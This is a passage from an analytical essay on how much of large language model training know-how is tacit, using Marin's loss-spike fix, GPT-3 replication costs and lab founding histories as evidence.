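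Procedures improve as people find faults in them. Once researchers had worked out why Kaplan's estimates were wrong, anyone could read the explanation and avoid the same mistakes. So judgement that few people had in 2021 may now be written down in a manual, and judgement is still needed for newer designs and larger runs.

A more sceptical explanation is that people with a reputation for good taste have been lucky. Lambert wrote in 2024 that the difference between a leading model and a failed run "can often be a coin flip", though he added that none of the individual improvements felt like luck. If 20 research leads each make four large bets with even odds, the chance that at least one of them wins all four is about 72 percent, and colleagues would probably attribute that person's record to exceptional talent. Because laboratories do so few large runs, a lead's record stays short for years.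 Wei's stories of success on the first or second try are also weak evidence of skill, since he does not report how many such attempts failed. To separate skill from luck, laboratories would have to record what their researchers predicted before each run, and none of these accounts includes such a record.

Luck probably doesn't explain everything, though. Reka trained several competitive models in quick succession with few trials, and its staff had the advantage of having seen the results of many experiments at their previous employers. Lambert likewise told Lex Fridman that frontier laboratories know from their own past runs which settings work with their code. Much of what looks like instinct may therefore be memory of unpublished results, including failures. In Collins's terms, this is concealed knowledge, and a rival who obtained these results would need less instinct.

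The rival would still have to judge which old results apply to a new situation. Tay notes that even people who had trained very good models before could get noticeably different results when the data, the cluster or the ideas changed. Reka's engineers had unfamiliar chips, different software and a new collection of text, so they could not just repeat what had worked at Google. They had to guess which lessons would carry over, and they had too little compute to check many of their guesses.

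## What reports, logs and open code can pass on

Reka's engineers brought much of what they had learned at Google with them in their heads. Other teams have tried to put such lessons into documents and software, where strangers can use them. Usually, someone notices a regularity, names it and writes it down. If it keeps proving useful, someone makes it a default setting in the software, and people then benefit from it without understanding it or even knowing it is there.

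Marin, the open model-building project, has kept an unusually clear record of such changes. It began at Stanford University in 2024 and joined the organisation Open Athena the next year. One small example is z-loss, a penalty that stops a model's raw scores from growing out of control. Marin's team tested whether using it by default would do any harm, and recorded the conclusion in its list of experiments: "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." The project's 32-billion-parameter model, Marin 32B, used the penalty with a weight of 0.0001. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists the same weight for Marin's largest model, which has 535 billion parameters and finished pretraining in November 2026. Anyone who copies those settings gets the penalty, even if they have never seen a run fail without it.

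Dial also gives a formula for the learning rate, which teams often find by trying several values:

learning rate = 0.0876 · T^(−0.346) · h^(−0.345) · √B,

where T is the number of training tokens, h the width of the model and B the number of tokens in each step. For 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and 46.1 million tokens per step, it gives about 0.00076. (Most of the model's weights use a rate 13/3 times as high.) A beginner can work this out in a minute, but the formula gives no hint of where it stops being reliable. Kaplan's scaling laws had the same weakness.

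Marin has also partly automated the choice of data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes software that sorts documents from 152 open datasets into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression that estimates test scores from the mixture. People still had to choose the groups and the tests, but another team can download the code and the results of the small runs.

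Most users of training software understand only part of it. Hugging Face counts 269,000 lines of code in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and rates it as hard for beginners. Engineers can run it without reading most of the code, until something goes wrong. Hugging Face wrote its own, much smaller framework, but its staff still noticed the random-seed bug in SmolLM3 only after training on a trillion tokens.

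### Is it just not worth writing down?

The economists Cowan, David and Foray argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that people call far too much knowledge tacit. They say most supposedly tacit knowledge stays unwritten because writing it down would cost more than it is worth. Someone has to develop a vocabulary, write the manual and keep it up to date, which is worthwhile only if enough people will use it. They also point out that experts can seem to rely on unspoken skill when they have learned a manual so well that nobody opens it any more.

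On this view, how much of a field's knowledge stays tacit depends partly on the effort needed to record it, and in model training some of it takes little effort to record. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) notes that Marin's software records the settings, code versions, datasets and measurements of every experiment. The benefits of publishing vary more, because Marin and Hugging Face want outsiders to use their methods, while a company that published its methods would mostly help its rivals. This could explain much of the difference between what open projects and companies publish, even if their engineers are equally good at explaining their work.

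Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, replied that the economists had failed to separate know-what (knowledge about the world) from know-how (skill). They added that people can rarely write down a whole body of knowledge without losing something. Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, drew on the philosopher John Searle to reject the sharp division between tacit and codified knowledge. If he is right, even reading a manual may take abilities that the manual can't supply.

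The weight of z-loss supports the economists' view, because a newcomer can copy the number and the software applies it. Hugging Face's advice to "identify what's worth testing, not just how to run tests" better supports their critics. It fits in one line, but reading it hardly makes a newcomer better at choosing experiments. The playbook suggests testing a change only if it would help the intended use or make training work better. That rules out some bad experiments but leaves far more than any team can run.

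Argonne National Laboratory (2026) attempts something similar in a course for supercomputer users new to language models, offering "do-this-not-that" rules from its own runs. The rules should help most when a student's problem looks like one the laboratory has already had.

### Four kinds of record

Longer records contain more of the history behind a model, but a reader may find it harder to tell which parts matter.

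| Record | Example | What it contains | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short model card | Marin 32B | Final design and test scores | Reasons and failed attempts |
| Detailed report | Olmo 3 | Data, settings, timetable and cost | Much of the research behind the recipe |
| Training playbook | Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* | Failures, and advice on what to test and in what order | The practice needed to apply the advice |
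| Fully open release with live records | Marin | Code, data, logs, discussions and abandoned attempts | Private advice, and a guide to what matters |

The design section of Marin's card for its 32-billion-parameter model lists a feature called QK-Norm, but Marin trained the model without it for the first 80,000 of 192,000 steps. The card links to a retrospective that explains the change, but a reader who looked only at the design section could copy the design without learning about the trouble that led to the change.

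A longer account can also leave out the difficult parts. Hugging Face's announcement *SmolLM3* offers a "complete recipe" for the model, with its architecture and exact data mixtures. Yet the company later wrote the playbook about training the same model. Lewis Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, explains in the lecture abstract *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that really mattered never reach the final paper.

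The *Olmo 3* report is unusually informative about training time and cost. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, including about nine days of post-training. At two dollars per chip-hour, this comes to $2.75 million. The figure excludes the work of developing the recipe, which the team did on models with seven billion parameters or fewer.

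The team also reports that it had to run several experiments to find good settings for each new base model, because the theory of post-training is "less developed". For the first round of fine-tuning, it tried four learning rates at once for 36 hours. A reader can copy this procedure but would have to repeat the search for a different model.

Some of the choices were a matter of judgement. The Olmo team ran a clustering algorithm on 23,000 scores from 70 models to group its tests by the abilities they measure. The team then set the number of groups by hand and moved a few tests. The report mentions both adjustments, but they don't amount to a rule that another team could apply to a different set of tests.

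The playbook explains much more about how to make decisions, but Hugging Face still calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline". Its staff expect a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. They advise newcomers to start from a proven design, because it already includes years of other people's corrections. Qwen's first models, for example, started from Llama's design, and Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's. The playbook's main rule is never to change anything without first testing that the change helps.

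Marin publishes its work as it happens, including the mistakes. It also publishes predictions, which could help distinguish research skill from luck. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that a 129-billion-parameter run finished within one percent of the loss the team had predicted. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction for the largest run. But these predictions mainly test the team's formulas, and an accurate forecast of one recipe's loss doesn't show that the team chose the best recipe.

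### Marin's loss spikes and QK-Norm

The Marin project began training Marin 32B in June 2025, and the run is a good example of how a lesson becomes a default. The project had one full-time research engineer at the time, guided by some PhD students, so one person kept the run going most days. The run's worst problem was a series of spikes, or sudden jumps in the loss, and other teams had already published the remedy.

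That remedy was QK-Norm. It changes attention, the part of a Transformer that sets how much each token draws on other tokens. For each pair of tokens, the model calculates a score from two lists of d numbers, a query q and a key k:

score = q·k / √d.

The model turns these scores into weights that add up to one. If q and k grow during training, some scores can become very large and nearly all the weight can go to a single token, which tends to make training unstable. QK-Norm rescales q and k so that the average of their squared values is one. Each then has length √d, so no score can be larger than √d. With Marin's d of 128, the limit is about 11, unless the model also learns to rescale q and k. Raschka writes in *QK-Norm* that the change looks almost negligible but has become a popular way to stabilise training.

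The Marin team already knew about QK-Norm. Several months earlier, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Ai2's previous family of open models, had described changes to improve stability. But Marin's 8-billion-parameter model and larger trial models had trained smoothly without QK-Norm. In an account written at the time, the team admits it had thought QK-Norm "wasn't a necessary idea, not for us".

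For about 70,000 steps, the loss jumped more often than it had in the smaller model but recovered each time. When someone from the project posted the curve publicly, some people said the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. They had a good record of the symptom but disagreed about whether it mattered. The table shows what the team did, according to Marin's retrospective.

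| Training step | What the team tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 56,400 | A tighter limit on the size of the gradients | The spikes continued |
| About 72,200 | A limit on unusually large changes to the parameters | The spikes continued, though they may have been milder |
| Before 80,000 | Skipping steps with unusually large changes | The spikes continued |
| Restart from 80,000 | Rebuilding the training algorithm's record of past changes | A few thousand stable steps, then more spikes |
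| Restart from 80,000 | A different training algorithm, Muon | Promising at first, then the loss began to climb |
| Restart from 80,000 | QK-Norm | The spikes disappeared |

The team turned to the last three remedies after a spike from which the loss did not fully recover. Adding QK-Norm made the loss worse at first, but it caught up within about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the whole run. The team also restarted the learning rate from a low value, which could have helped. But the instability had soon returned after the first of the other restarts, so restarting alone probably was not the cure. It is harder to tell how much QK-Norm contributed in OLMo 2 because, as Raschka points out, its developers also moved other normalisation steps.

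Afterwards, the team wrote that it should have tested QK-Norm earlier. The design of the 535-billion-parameter model now includes a version with a fixed multiplier of 1.3. In September 2026 Hall described that model's training run as going "almost boringly well", although by the usual rule of thumb it needed about twice as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter one. By then Marin had ten full-time staff instead of one and another year's experience, so the written settings can't be the only reason the run went well.

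Before the spikes, the Marin team had the know-what but lacked the know-how to see that it applied to their model. This supports Johnson and colleagues. Cowan and colleagues could reply that anyone who copies the new design no longer needs that know-how. Both points seem right, but the second holds only while new runs are similar enough to old ones for the default to work. The rule may not be strictly necessary. The Marin team notes in its retrospective that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, possibly because Meta's other settings were better tuned.

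A second fault concerned the order of the training data. The software picked the item for position x with the formula

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N,

where N is the number of items and a shares no factor with N. The formula uses each item exactly once, so it passes an obvious test. But if N is 1,000, a is 3 and b is 0, it picks items 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on, which all come from the same part of the collection. Near the end of the run, the training loss suddenly settled at a different level, while the loss on held-out text stayed the same. The team suspected the shuffle and replaced it with one that mixes the data more thoroughly. The jump did not return, and the new shuffle became the default.

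A third fault came from an old copy of a mathematics dataset that included questions from a standard test. The team had changed its code to remove the questions, but the old copy was still stored on the cluster and the run used it, so the team could not have found the fault just by reading its current code. Although the model had trained on them, it scored about 22 points lower on that test than the weakest model in the comparison, because it had learned the questions in a different format. The score was in the record, but someone found the fault only because the score looked strange enough to investigate.

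### Has anyone repeated a large run from documents alone?

A complete record should in principle let outsiders repeat a whole training run. No public account seems to describe anyone doing this for a large model without also asking the people who trained it, and the closest examples are partial.

Engineers from PyTorch and the cloud company Nebius ran the 671-billion-parameter design of DeepSeek-V3 with open software on 256 chips, but only to measure its speed. They tracked the loss for 1,500 steps on a 16-billion-parameter version. NVIDIA publishes a single command that starts pretraining a model with the design of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. In one check, the company ran it for 100 steps on 16 chips and the loss fell from 12.4 to 6.1, which shows that the program starts and the model begins to learn. Marin 32B, however, trained for about 70,000 steps before its spikes became persistent.

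Marin 32B comes closer in scale. The team took the model's dimensions from OLMo 2, its original design from Llama 3, much of its data from a public Nvidia collection, and QK-Norm from Qwen3. It combined these into a new recipe rather than repeating an old one, and it relied on advice as well as documents. Luca Soldaini, who works on the Olmo models, suggested skipping bad steps. In its retrospective, the team thanks him and five others by name for advice on the spikes, along with "many people privately".

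Hugging Face has also led or joined several attempts to match closed models, including BLOOM, an open counterpart to GPT-3, and StarCoder, which aimed to reproduce OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI had not released the data or training code for either model, so these projects had to develop much of the recipe themselves. Their success shows that a team can build a similarly capable model using different methods, but it is little evidence of how well a complete set of instructions would work.

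The lack of full repetitions is weak evidence that they are impossible. Repeating Olmo 3's training would cost something like $2.75 million, and few funders would see much point in paying that for a model anyone can download for free. A cheaper test would be to start from a saved checkpoint, train for a short stretch and compare the loss with the published log. For example, a team with Marin's checkpoint from step 80,000 could repeat the switch to QK-Norm and the recovery with about 10 billion tokens. This would test whether the team could operate the software and follow the instructions, but not whether it could have found the remedy itself.

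### Secret, or hard to put into words?

Many companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without releasing the training data. Lambert (2026) points out in *Open Language Models* that Nvidia releases much of the data for its Nemotron models, but not all of it. Marin's team could copy QK-Norm from Qwen3 but did not know what data Qwen's developers had used.

Secrecy seems to matter especially in post-training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public. Marin built its own open software and data for Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model. Other new laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams to build private software, sometimes releasing weaker versions of it. Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Private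 data and software probably explain part of that gap, but differences in compute, staff and experience might too.

Other details, such as the best post-training settings for a new model, are missing because nobody knows them yet. Even Olmo's experienced developers had to search for these settings.

Marin has few deliberate secrets, so its team's questions are a good guide to what documents fail to pass on. In 2025 the team had thorough logs and published remedies, but its members still asked people questions, mostly about what the spikes meant and whether they were dangerous. Feuer says that all the information needed to reproduce Snowball is public on GitHub, which holds the code and records of experiments, and on Discord, a chat service. Newcomers can search old conversations on Discord, but Marin also invites people to ask its team questions there, and anyone who does is no longer working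 from documents alone.

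## Ways of measuring tacit knowledge

Marin's records show that its engineers needed other people's advice, but not how much longer the work would have taken without it. Nobody can observe tacit knowledge directly, so researchers have measured things it ought to affect, such as how long a second group takes to repeat a success, how many people that group needs, and how much better a company does once experienced people join. All of these also depend on other things, such as money and interest, which can easily hide the effect of skill.

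### How long a second success takes

Replication lag is the time between one group's first success and another group's independent repetition of it. It is easy to measure because it needs only two dates, but hard to interpret because it also depends on how much effort other groups make. The lag was about 20 years for the sapphire measurement and four years for the atomic bomb. This does not mean the sapphire measurement took five times as much tacit knowledge, because the Soviet government badly wanted a bomb, while few Western physicists spent those 20 years trying to measure sapphire.

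It helps to think of the lag as a sum:

lag = time to take an interest + time to get money and equipment + time to do the work + time to publish.

Missing know-how mainly lengthens the time to do the work. The other three terms can be much larger.

The most detailed study of such a lag in AI is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote in 2022. It follows the spread of models like GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI published in May 2020, when very few organisations could have trained it. Cottier counted a model as a replication if its developer trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within two percent of the original on the same tests. By this standard, the first replication was Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3. Other definitions of successful replication give much shorter lags.

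| Event | Months after OpenAI published GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model | 7 |
| The South Korean company Naver announced a model of similar size | 12 |
| Meta published OPT-175B, an explicit replication | 23 |

DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before GPT-3 came out in May 2020. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that this work started soon after he arrived in October 2019, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google did not publish a much better model until April 2022. A former Google engineer thought the company clearly had the resources to match GPT-3 even before OpenAI trained it, but was unsure whether it would have been a priority. Google's lag therefore probably reflects its interests more than its skill.

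Meta's 23-month lag has a similar problem. Cottier estimated that the OPT-175B project took 78 days from start to finished model, about 11 percent of the lag. More experienced staff working twice as fast would have shortened the lag by less than six weeks. Meta's engineers may have spent part of the other 20 months learning on smaller models, but the two dates can't show this.

Meta may not have succeeded. After Cottier published the study, readers pointed out that people who used OPT-175B often found it much worse than GPT-3, despite its similar test scores. He replied that if he were starting again, he probably wouldn't class OPT-175B as a successful replication. On that view, the lag for an exact copy was longer than 23 months.

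### What the second success costs

A team that can read about what works should need fewer people and less compute than the team that had to discover it. Cottier's comparison seems to show this clearly.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million | $6 million |

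Meta's final run was about seven times cheaper than GPT-3's. But Meta used a newer Nvidia chip, which could be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI had used and cost about the same to rent, so better know-how can explain little of the difference. Cottier's 90 percent range for the cost of GPT-3's final run is also wide, at $5 million to $33 million, so the chips alone might account for all of it.

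The total cost looks more useful because a team that lacks tacit knowledge should waste more compute on failed attempts, but Cottier had no records of what either company spent on trials. He assumed that total spending was about three times the cost of the final run, with a range of two to five, based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. He applied the same assumption to both companies, so the fall from $49 million to $6 million mostly reflects the fall in the cost of the final run and doesn't show whether Meta made fewer mistakes.

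The smaller team is better evidence that the task had become easier, since faster chips don't obviously reduce the number of engineers a project needs. Cottier counted people from the contributions listed in each paper, leaving out those who worked only on topics like bias and social impact. Public software probably explains some of the reduction. By the time Meta trained its model, engineers could download Megatron-LM, which does much of the work of dividing a model among chips. If so, the fall from 25 people to 11 partly measures how much knowledge had moved into code, and doesn't show how much tacit knowledge the 11 still had.

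### Using compute to make up for inexperience

Cottier also estimated how far money could make up for a lack of skill. With a total compute budget of about $2 million (range $0.5 million to $5 million), he thought that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022. With about $10 million (range $3 million to $30 million), he thought that four people would be enough if they had a combined two years of full-time experience working on models with at least a billion parameters.

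The reasoning behind these figures uses a simple formula for the total compute budget B:

B = K · Q · p · D / U.

Here Q is the amount of compute in the final run and p is the ordinary rental price of a unit of compute on a chip working at full speed. D is the fraction of that price the team actually pays, U is the fraction of the chips' top speed that it achieves, and K is its total compute spending divided by the cost of the final run. For GPT-3, Q times p came to about $0.8 million at 2022 prices. Putting Cottier's example values into the formula gives these budgets:

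| Team | K | U | D | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top laboratory | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | $1.0 million |
| Start-up with four fairly experienced engineers | 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with a little experience | 5 | 0.30 | 0.63 | $8.6 million |

The least experienced team needs nearly nine times as much money as the top laboratory. D accounts for a factor of 2.1, and it depends mostly on whether a team owns its chips or can commit to renting them for years. Only K and U have much to do with skill, and together they account for a factor of about four. So by Cottier's numbers, inexperience would have roughly quadrupled the cost of replicating GPT-3, and a rich newcomer could have afforded that.

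These are informed guesses more than measurements. Cottier chose the values to be plausible and was 70 percent confident in the overall picture. He also defined talent broadly, as all knowledge and experience, and said his study concerned things like models, code and datasets and left tacit knowledge aside. An engineer who memorised the Megatron-LM manual would count as more talented in this formula, even though that knowledge is codified.

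### EleutherAI

The only other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 that Cottier found shows how misleading replication lag can be. EleutherAI, an online research group, set out in July 2020 to build a public version of the model. According to *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's own account, its early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields outside machine learning. By early 2022 the group had trained GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and used about 30 percent as much compute as GPT-3. It was clearly worse than GPT-3, so Cottier counted the attempt as unsuccessful.

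The group's chips ran at about 38 percent of their top speed, and the final run took two thirds of the group's compute, which makes K equal to 1.5. Dividing K by U gives 4.0, the same as for the top laboratory in the table. By this measure, the volunteers, two of whom did most of the work, were as efficient as Cottier expected the best companies to be. The lag alone might suggest that they lacked the tacit knowledge for the job.

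The group got its compute free from a cloud company called CoreWeave, but CoreWeave's budget and a chip shortage limited the supply. Sid Black, who did the most work on the model, told Cottier that compute had held the group back more than talent had. Black put the chance that the group had enough talent to match GPT-3 at around 40 to 50 percent. Cottier thought this was probably overconfident, because the group never got to attempt the larger model and would have met problems it hadn't foreseen. But Cottier was unsure himself. In one part of the study he was 65 percent confident that the group could have succeeded with enough compute, and in another he said only that it seemed more than 20 percent likely.

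A volunteer group can also decide that a smaller model is good enough, or choose to work on something else. The missing replication would then reflect a choice, as Google's delay probably did, but an outsider would see only that no model of GPT-3's size appeared.

The group's low K doesn't prove great skill either. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, said they could not afford as much testing as they should have done, and "probably got a bit lucky". A team with little money may have a low K simply because it can't pay for many trials. The members had already trained several smaller models, one with six billion parameters, and had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures for the 20-billion-parameter model don't include the cost of gaining that experience.

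Part of what EleutherAI lacked may have been a published result. In March 2022, two months after the group finished training, DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data. Cottier calculated from its formula that a model with 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3's loss with about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than the 0.93 × 10²³ EleutherAI had just used. With the formula and a much larger dataset, the group might have come close to GPT-3 using almost the same chips. The calculation predicts loss, which is only a rough guide to how well a model performs on tests, but it suggests that this written finding would have helped about as much as tripling the compute.

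### What happens when experienced people arrive

Researchers can look at what changes when experienced people start working with a company, instead of comparing separate groups. Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby did this for biotechnology, where the new techniques for working with genes came from a fairly small number of very productive academics, whom they call star scientists. They treated articles coauthored by a star and a company's own scientists as a sign that the two had worked together in the laboratory. Coauthorship is better evidence of contact with a company than a star's membership of its advisory board.

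In *Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, Zucker and Darby found that companies began to use biotechnology where and when star scientists were actively publishing. For every nine articles that academic stars wrote with a company's scientists, the company had about three more products in development, one more on the market and 1,550 more employees. They concluded that commercial success required stars and company scientists to work closely together at the laboratory bench.

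The estimate implies about 170 extra employees per article, and it is hard to believe that writing one more article would have caused a company to grow that much. More likely, the articles were partly a sign of other advantages. Stars could choose whom to work with and presumably preferred companies with good prospects. A famous collaborator may also attract investors and able recruits, who would help the company even if the star taught nobody anything.

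Even if the stars caused the growth, they may have brought unpublished results, materials or new ideas as well as laboratory skill. Some of what they brought could have been written down. A cleaner test would use arrivals unrelated to the company's prospects, such as a star who moved to a city because of a spouse's job. Studies of AI laboratories would have the extra problem that an experienced engineer often joins at about the same time as a large new supply of chips arrives.

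### Can chips replace people?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above one, companies can replace people with compute, or compute with people, fairly easily. If it is close to zero, they need the two in fixed proportions, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for AI research to find out whether AI systems that did the work of researchers could speed up progress without more chips. The estimate also bears on whether chips can make up for a shortage of skilled people.

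Their basic method uses the equation

ln(C/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant,

where C is the compute a company uses for research, H is its number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is one, companies will use twice as much compute per employee. If σ is zero, they won't change the ratio at all.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The basic equation gave a σ of 2.58, so a doubling of relative wages would go with about six times as much compute per employee. They then tried a version that assumes researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, so the compute required for each experiment grows over time. The estimate of σ was then −0.10, which is impossible in their model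 but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether small experiments are good enough, the same problem teams face when they choose a recipe. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as similar across several checks, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the basic estimate fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line of one. Even the finding that chips can easily replace people is therefore fragile.

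The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as training for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the ratio they use to count near-frontier experiments, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

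Even with better data, it would be hard to learn about tacit knowledge from σ, because H counts everyone equally. An engineer who has rescued ten failing runs adds one to the total, as does a new graduate or someone in finance. A high σ would show that companies can replace staff with chips, but the staff replaced might be the least experienced. To measure the value of experience, a study would have to count veterans and newcomers separately and find out how much compute it takes to replace each.

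### How often a paper is enough

Researchers can also give capable people a document and count how often they reproduce the work it describes. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) covers attempts to implement 255 machine learning papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the original code. About 63.5 percent of the attempts succeeded.

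The other 36.5 percent does not measure the share of papers that depend on tacit knowledge, because some of the original results may have been mistaken and some papers may have left out a setting that would fit on one line. The successes may also have depended on tacit knowledge, since Raff is a machine-learning researcher and brought a good deal of experience to each test. A newcomer with the same papers would probably have succeeded less often.

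Raff also found that attempts went better when the original authors helped. Contact with the authors may have made the difference, but *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, points out that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. It adds that large replication projects in other fields found no similar benefit from involving the original authors. The contrast could reflect a real difference between machine learning and those fields, or it could result from selection in which authors helped.

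### An experiment that would isolate experience

To isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, researchers would have to give teams the same compute and documents and vary only their access to an experienced person. Nobody seems to have done this for language model training, although it would cost less than many training runs.

Suppose the organisers recruit 30 teams of four engineers who have studied machine learning but never worked on a large training run. Every team gets the same chips, AI assistants and fully open model release to learn from, and has three months to reach a set loss on held-out text. The organisers randomly split the teams into three groups of ten. Teams in the first group get a few hours a week with an adviser who has worked on several large runs. Those in the second get an equally able adviser without that experience, to account for the help any extra colleague might give.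 Those in the third work alone.

The main result would be the total compute each team used to reach the target, including failed attempts. If teams with an experienced adviser typically needed half as much compute as teams with an inexperienced one, the adviser's experience would be worth as much as doubling the compute. The organisers could also count days and failed runs. They would need to include teams that never reached the target, since leaving them out would make the task look easier than it was.

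Training a model with seven billion parameters on 240 billion tokens takes about 10²² FLOP. That is roughly 7,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed, or $14,000 at two dollars an hour. If each of the 30 teams could spend five times as much, compute would cost at most $2.1 million in total, less than one training of Olmo 3's largest reasoning model. Salaries would cost more, since three months' work by 120 engineers at $150,000 a year comes to $4.5 million.

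Ten teams per group is a small sample. If equally well-supplied teams commonly differ by a factor of about 1.6 in the compute they need, the experiment would reliably detect an adviser who halved the compute but could easily miss one who cut it by a quarter.

Advisers from a leading company might pass on secrets that a leaked document could also have supplied, so it would be better to hire people from open projects such as Marin. The organisers should record all the advice and then give an edited transcript to ten new teams. If those teams did as well as the advised ones, the missing knowledge was relational, in Collins's sense, and is now written down in the transcript. If they did worse, some of the benefit probably depended on contact, though the transcript might also have failed to cover the new teams' problems.

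Existing proposals would vary the amount of labour but not its experience. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how well compute and labour replace each other, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that laboratories give teams random amounts of both. As cheaper substitutes, it proposes using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. At almost no cost, a survey could also ask how much a team would slow down if able newcomers replaced half of its veterans, though the answers would only be opinions.

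The experiment's biggest weakness is its scale. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model trained smoothly and its 32-billion-parameter model did not, so a test with small models could miss the problems for which experience matters most. The organisers could partly address this by giving each team a checkpoint from a real large run, saved shortly before the run went wrong, and asking the team to rescue it. Marin's recovery with QK-Norm took about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the compute in the small run above. The failure would have to be unpublished, or the teams could look up the answer.

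## Whether new laboratories needed people from old ones

The AI industry offers a rough natural experiment on whether new laboratories need people from old ones. In Collins's study, every laboratory that learned to build a TEA laser had learned from someone with a working one. If training a frontier model is similar, the only new laboratories to reach the frontier should be those with people who learned the work at a laboratory already there.

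Several laboratories founded since 2021 have had enough money to try to train a competitive model. The table covers five of them. "Competitive" here means roughly matching a model that a leading company was selling at the time, which is a lower standard than matching the frontier.

| Laboratory | Where founders and lead trainers had worked | From founding to a competitive model | Compute or money available | What was already public |
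|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | About 26 months (Claude, March 2023) | About $700 million raised by spring 2022 | The GPT-3 paper and the first scaling laws |
| Mistral | Meta, DeepMind | About 8 months (Mixtral, December 2023) | €105 million in its first funding round | Chinchilla scaling, Llama's design and weights |
| xAI | DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | About 23 months (Grok 3, February 2025) | About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips or more | The same, plus detailed reports on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by the end |
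| Moonshot | Google, Meta | About 28 months (Kimi K2, July 2025) | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2's pretraining | The same, plus DeepSeek-V3's weights |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer (a Chinese hedge fund), Chinese universities | About 20 months (R1, January 2025) | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the pretraining of V3, on which R1 is built | Chinchilla scaling, the Llama models and their reports |

The first four fit the prediction, Anthropic most closely. Its founders included Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked out the first scaling laws. By December 2021 they had published experiments on a model with 52 billion parameters. This was more the same people continuing their work at a new company than knowledge spreading to others. Similarly, one of Mistral's founders had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind and the other two on Llama at Meta.

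Moonshot's link to the older laboratories is weaker. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, did research at Google and Meta during his doctorate in the United States, but that was before GPT-3 existed, so he can't have learned there how to train a model of that size.

These four cases are weak evidence that new laboratories needed people from old ones. A start-up needs hundreds of millions of dollars before it can try to train a large model, and investors prefer founders who have done the work before, so almost every new laboratory with enough money will have veterans whether or not it needs them. DeepSeek is more informative because a hedge fund paid for it, so its founders did not have to impress outside investors with their careers.

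The times in the table don't do much to answer the question either. DeepSeek was slightly quicker than xAI with far fewer chips, but xAI also had to build one of the world's largest clusters in that time. Mistral was quickest partly because Mixtral only had to match GPT-3.5, nine months after GPT-4 came out.

### Veterans who fell behind

The prediction is that experienced people are necessary, not that they are enough. After training Llama 3, Meta had as much recent experience with large training runs as almost any laboratory, and more money than most. Yet Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many of its users, and Meta postponed the largest version.

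Interconnects judged from the long gaps between Meta's releases that the company had excellent staff and resources but was still looking for a culture that made full use of them. It added that Google, whose researchers invented the Transformer, took longer than the other leading companies to organise itself well. In mid-2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which suggests that its own leaders thought staffing was at least part of the problem.

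Meta had also lost people, including the two who left to help found Mistral, so it is hard to say whether the company lacked the right people or had them and couldn't get them to work together. Either way, the number of veterans at a laboratory would have been a poor predictor of how well it did in 2025.

### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

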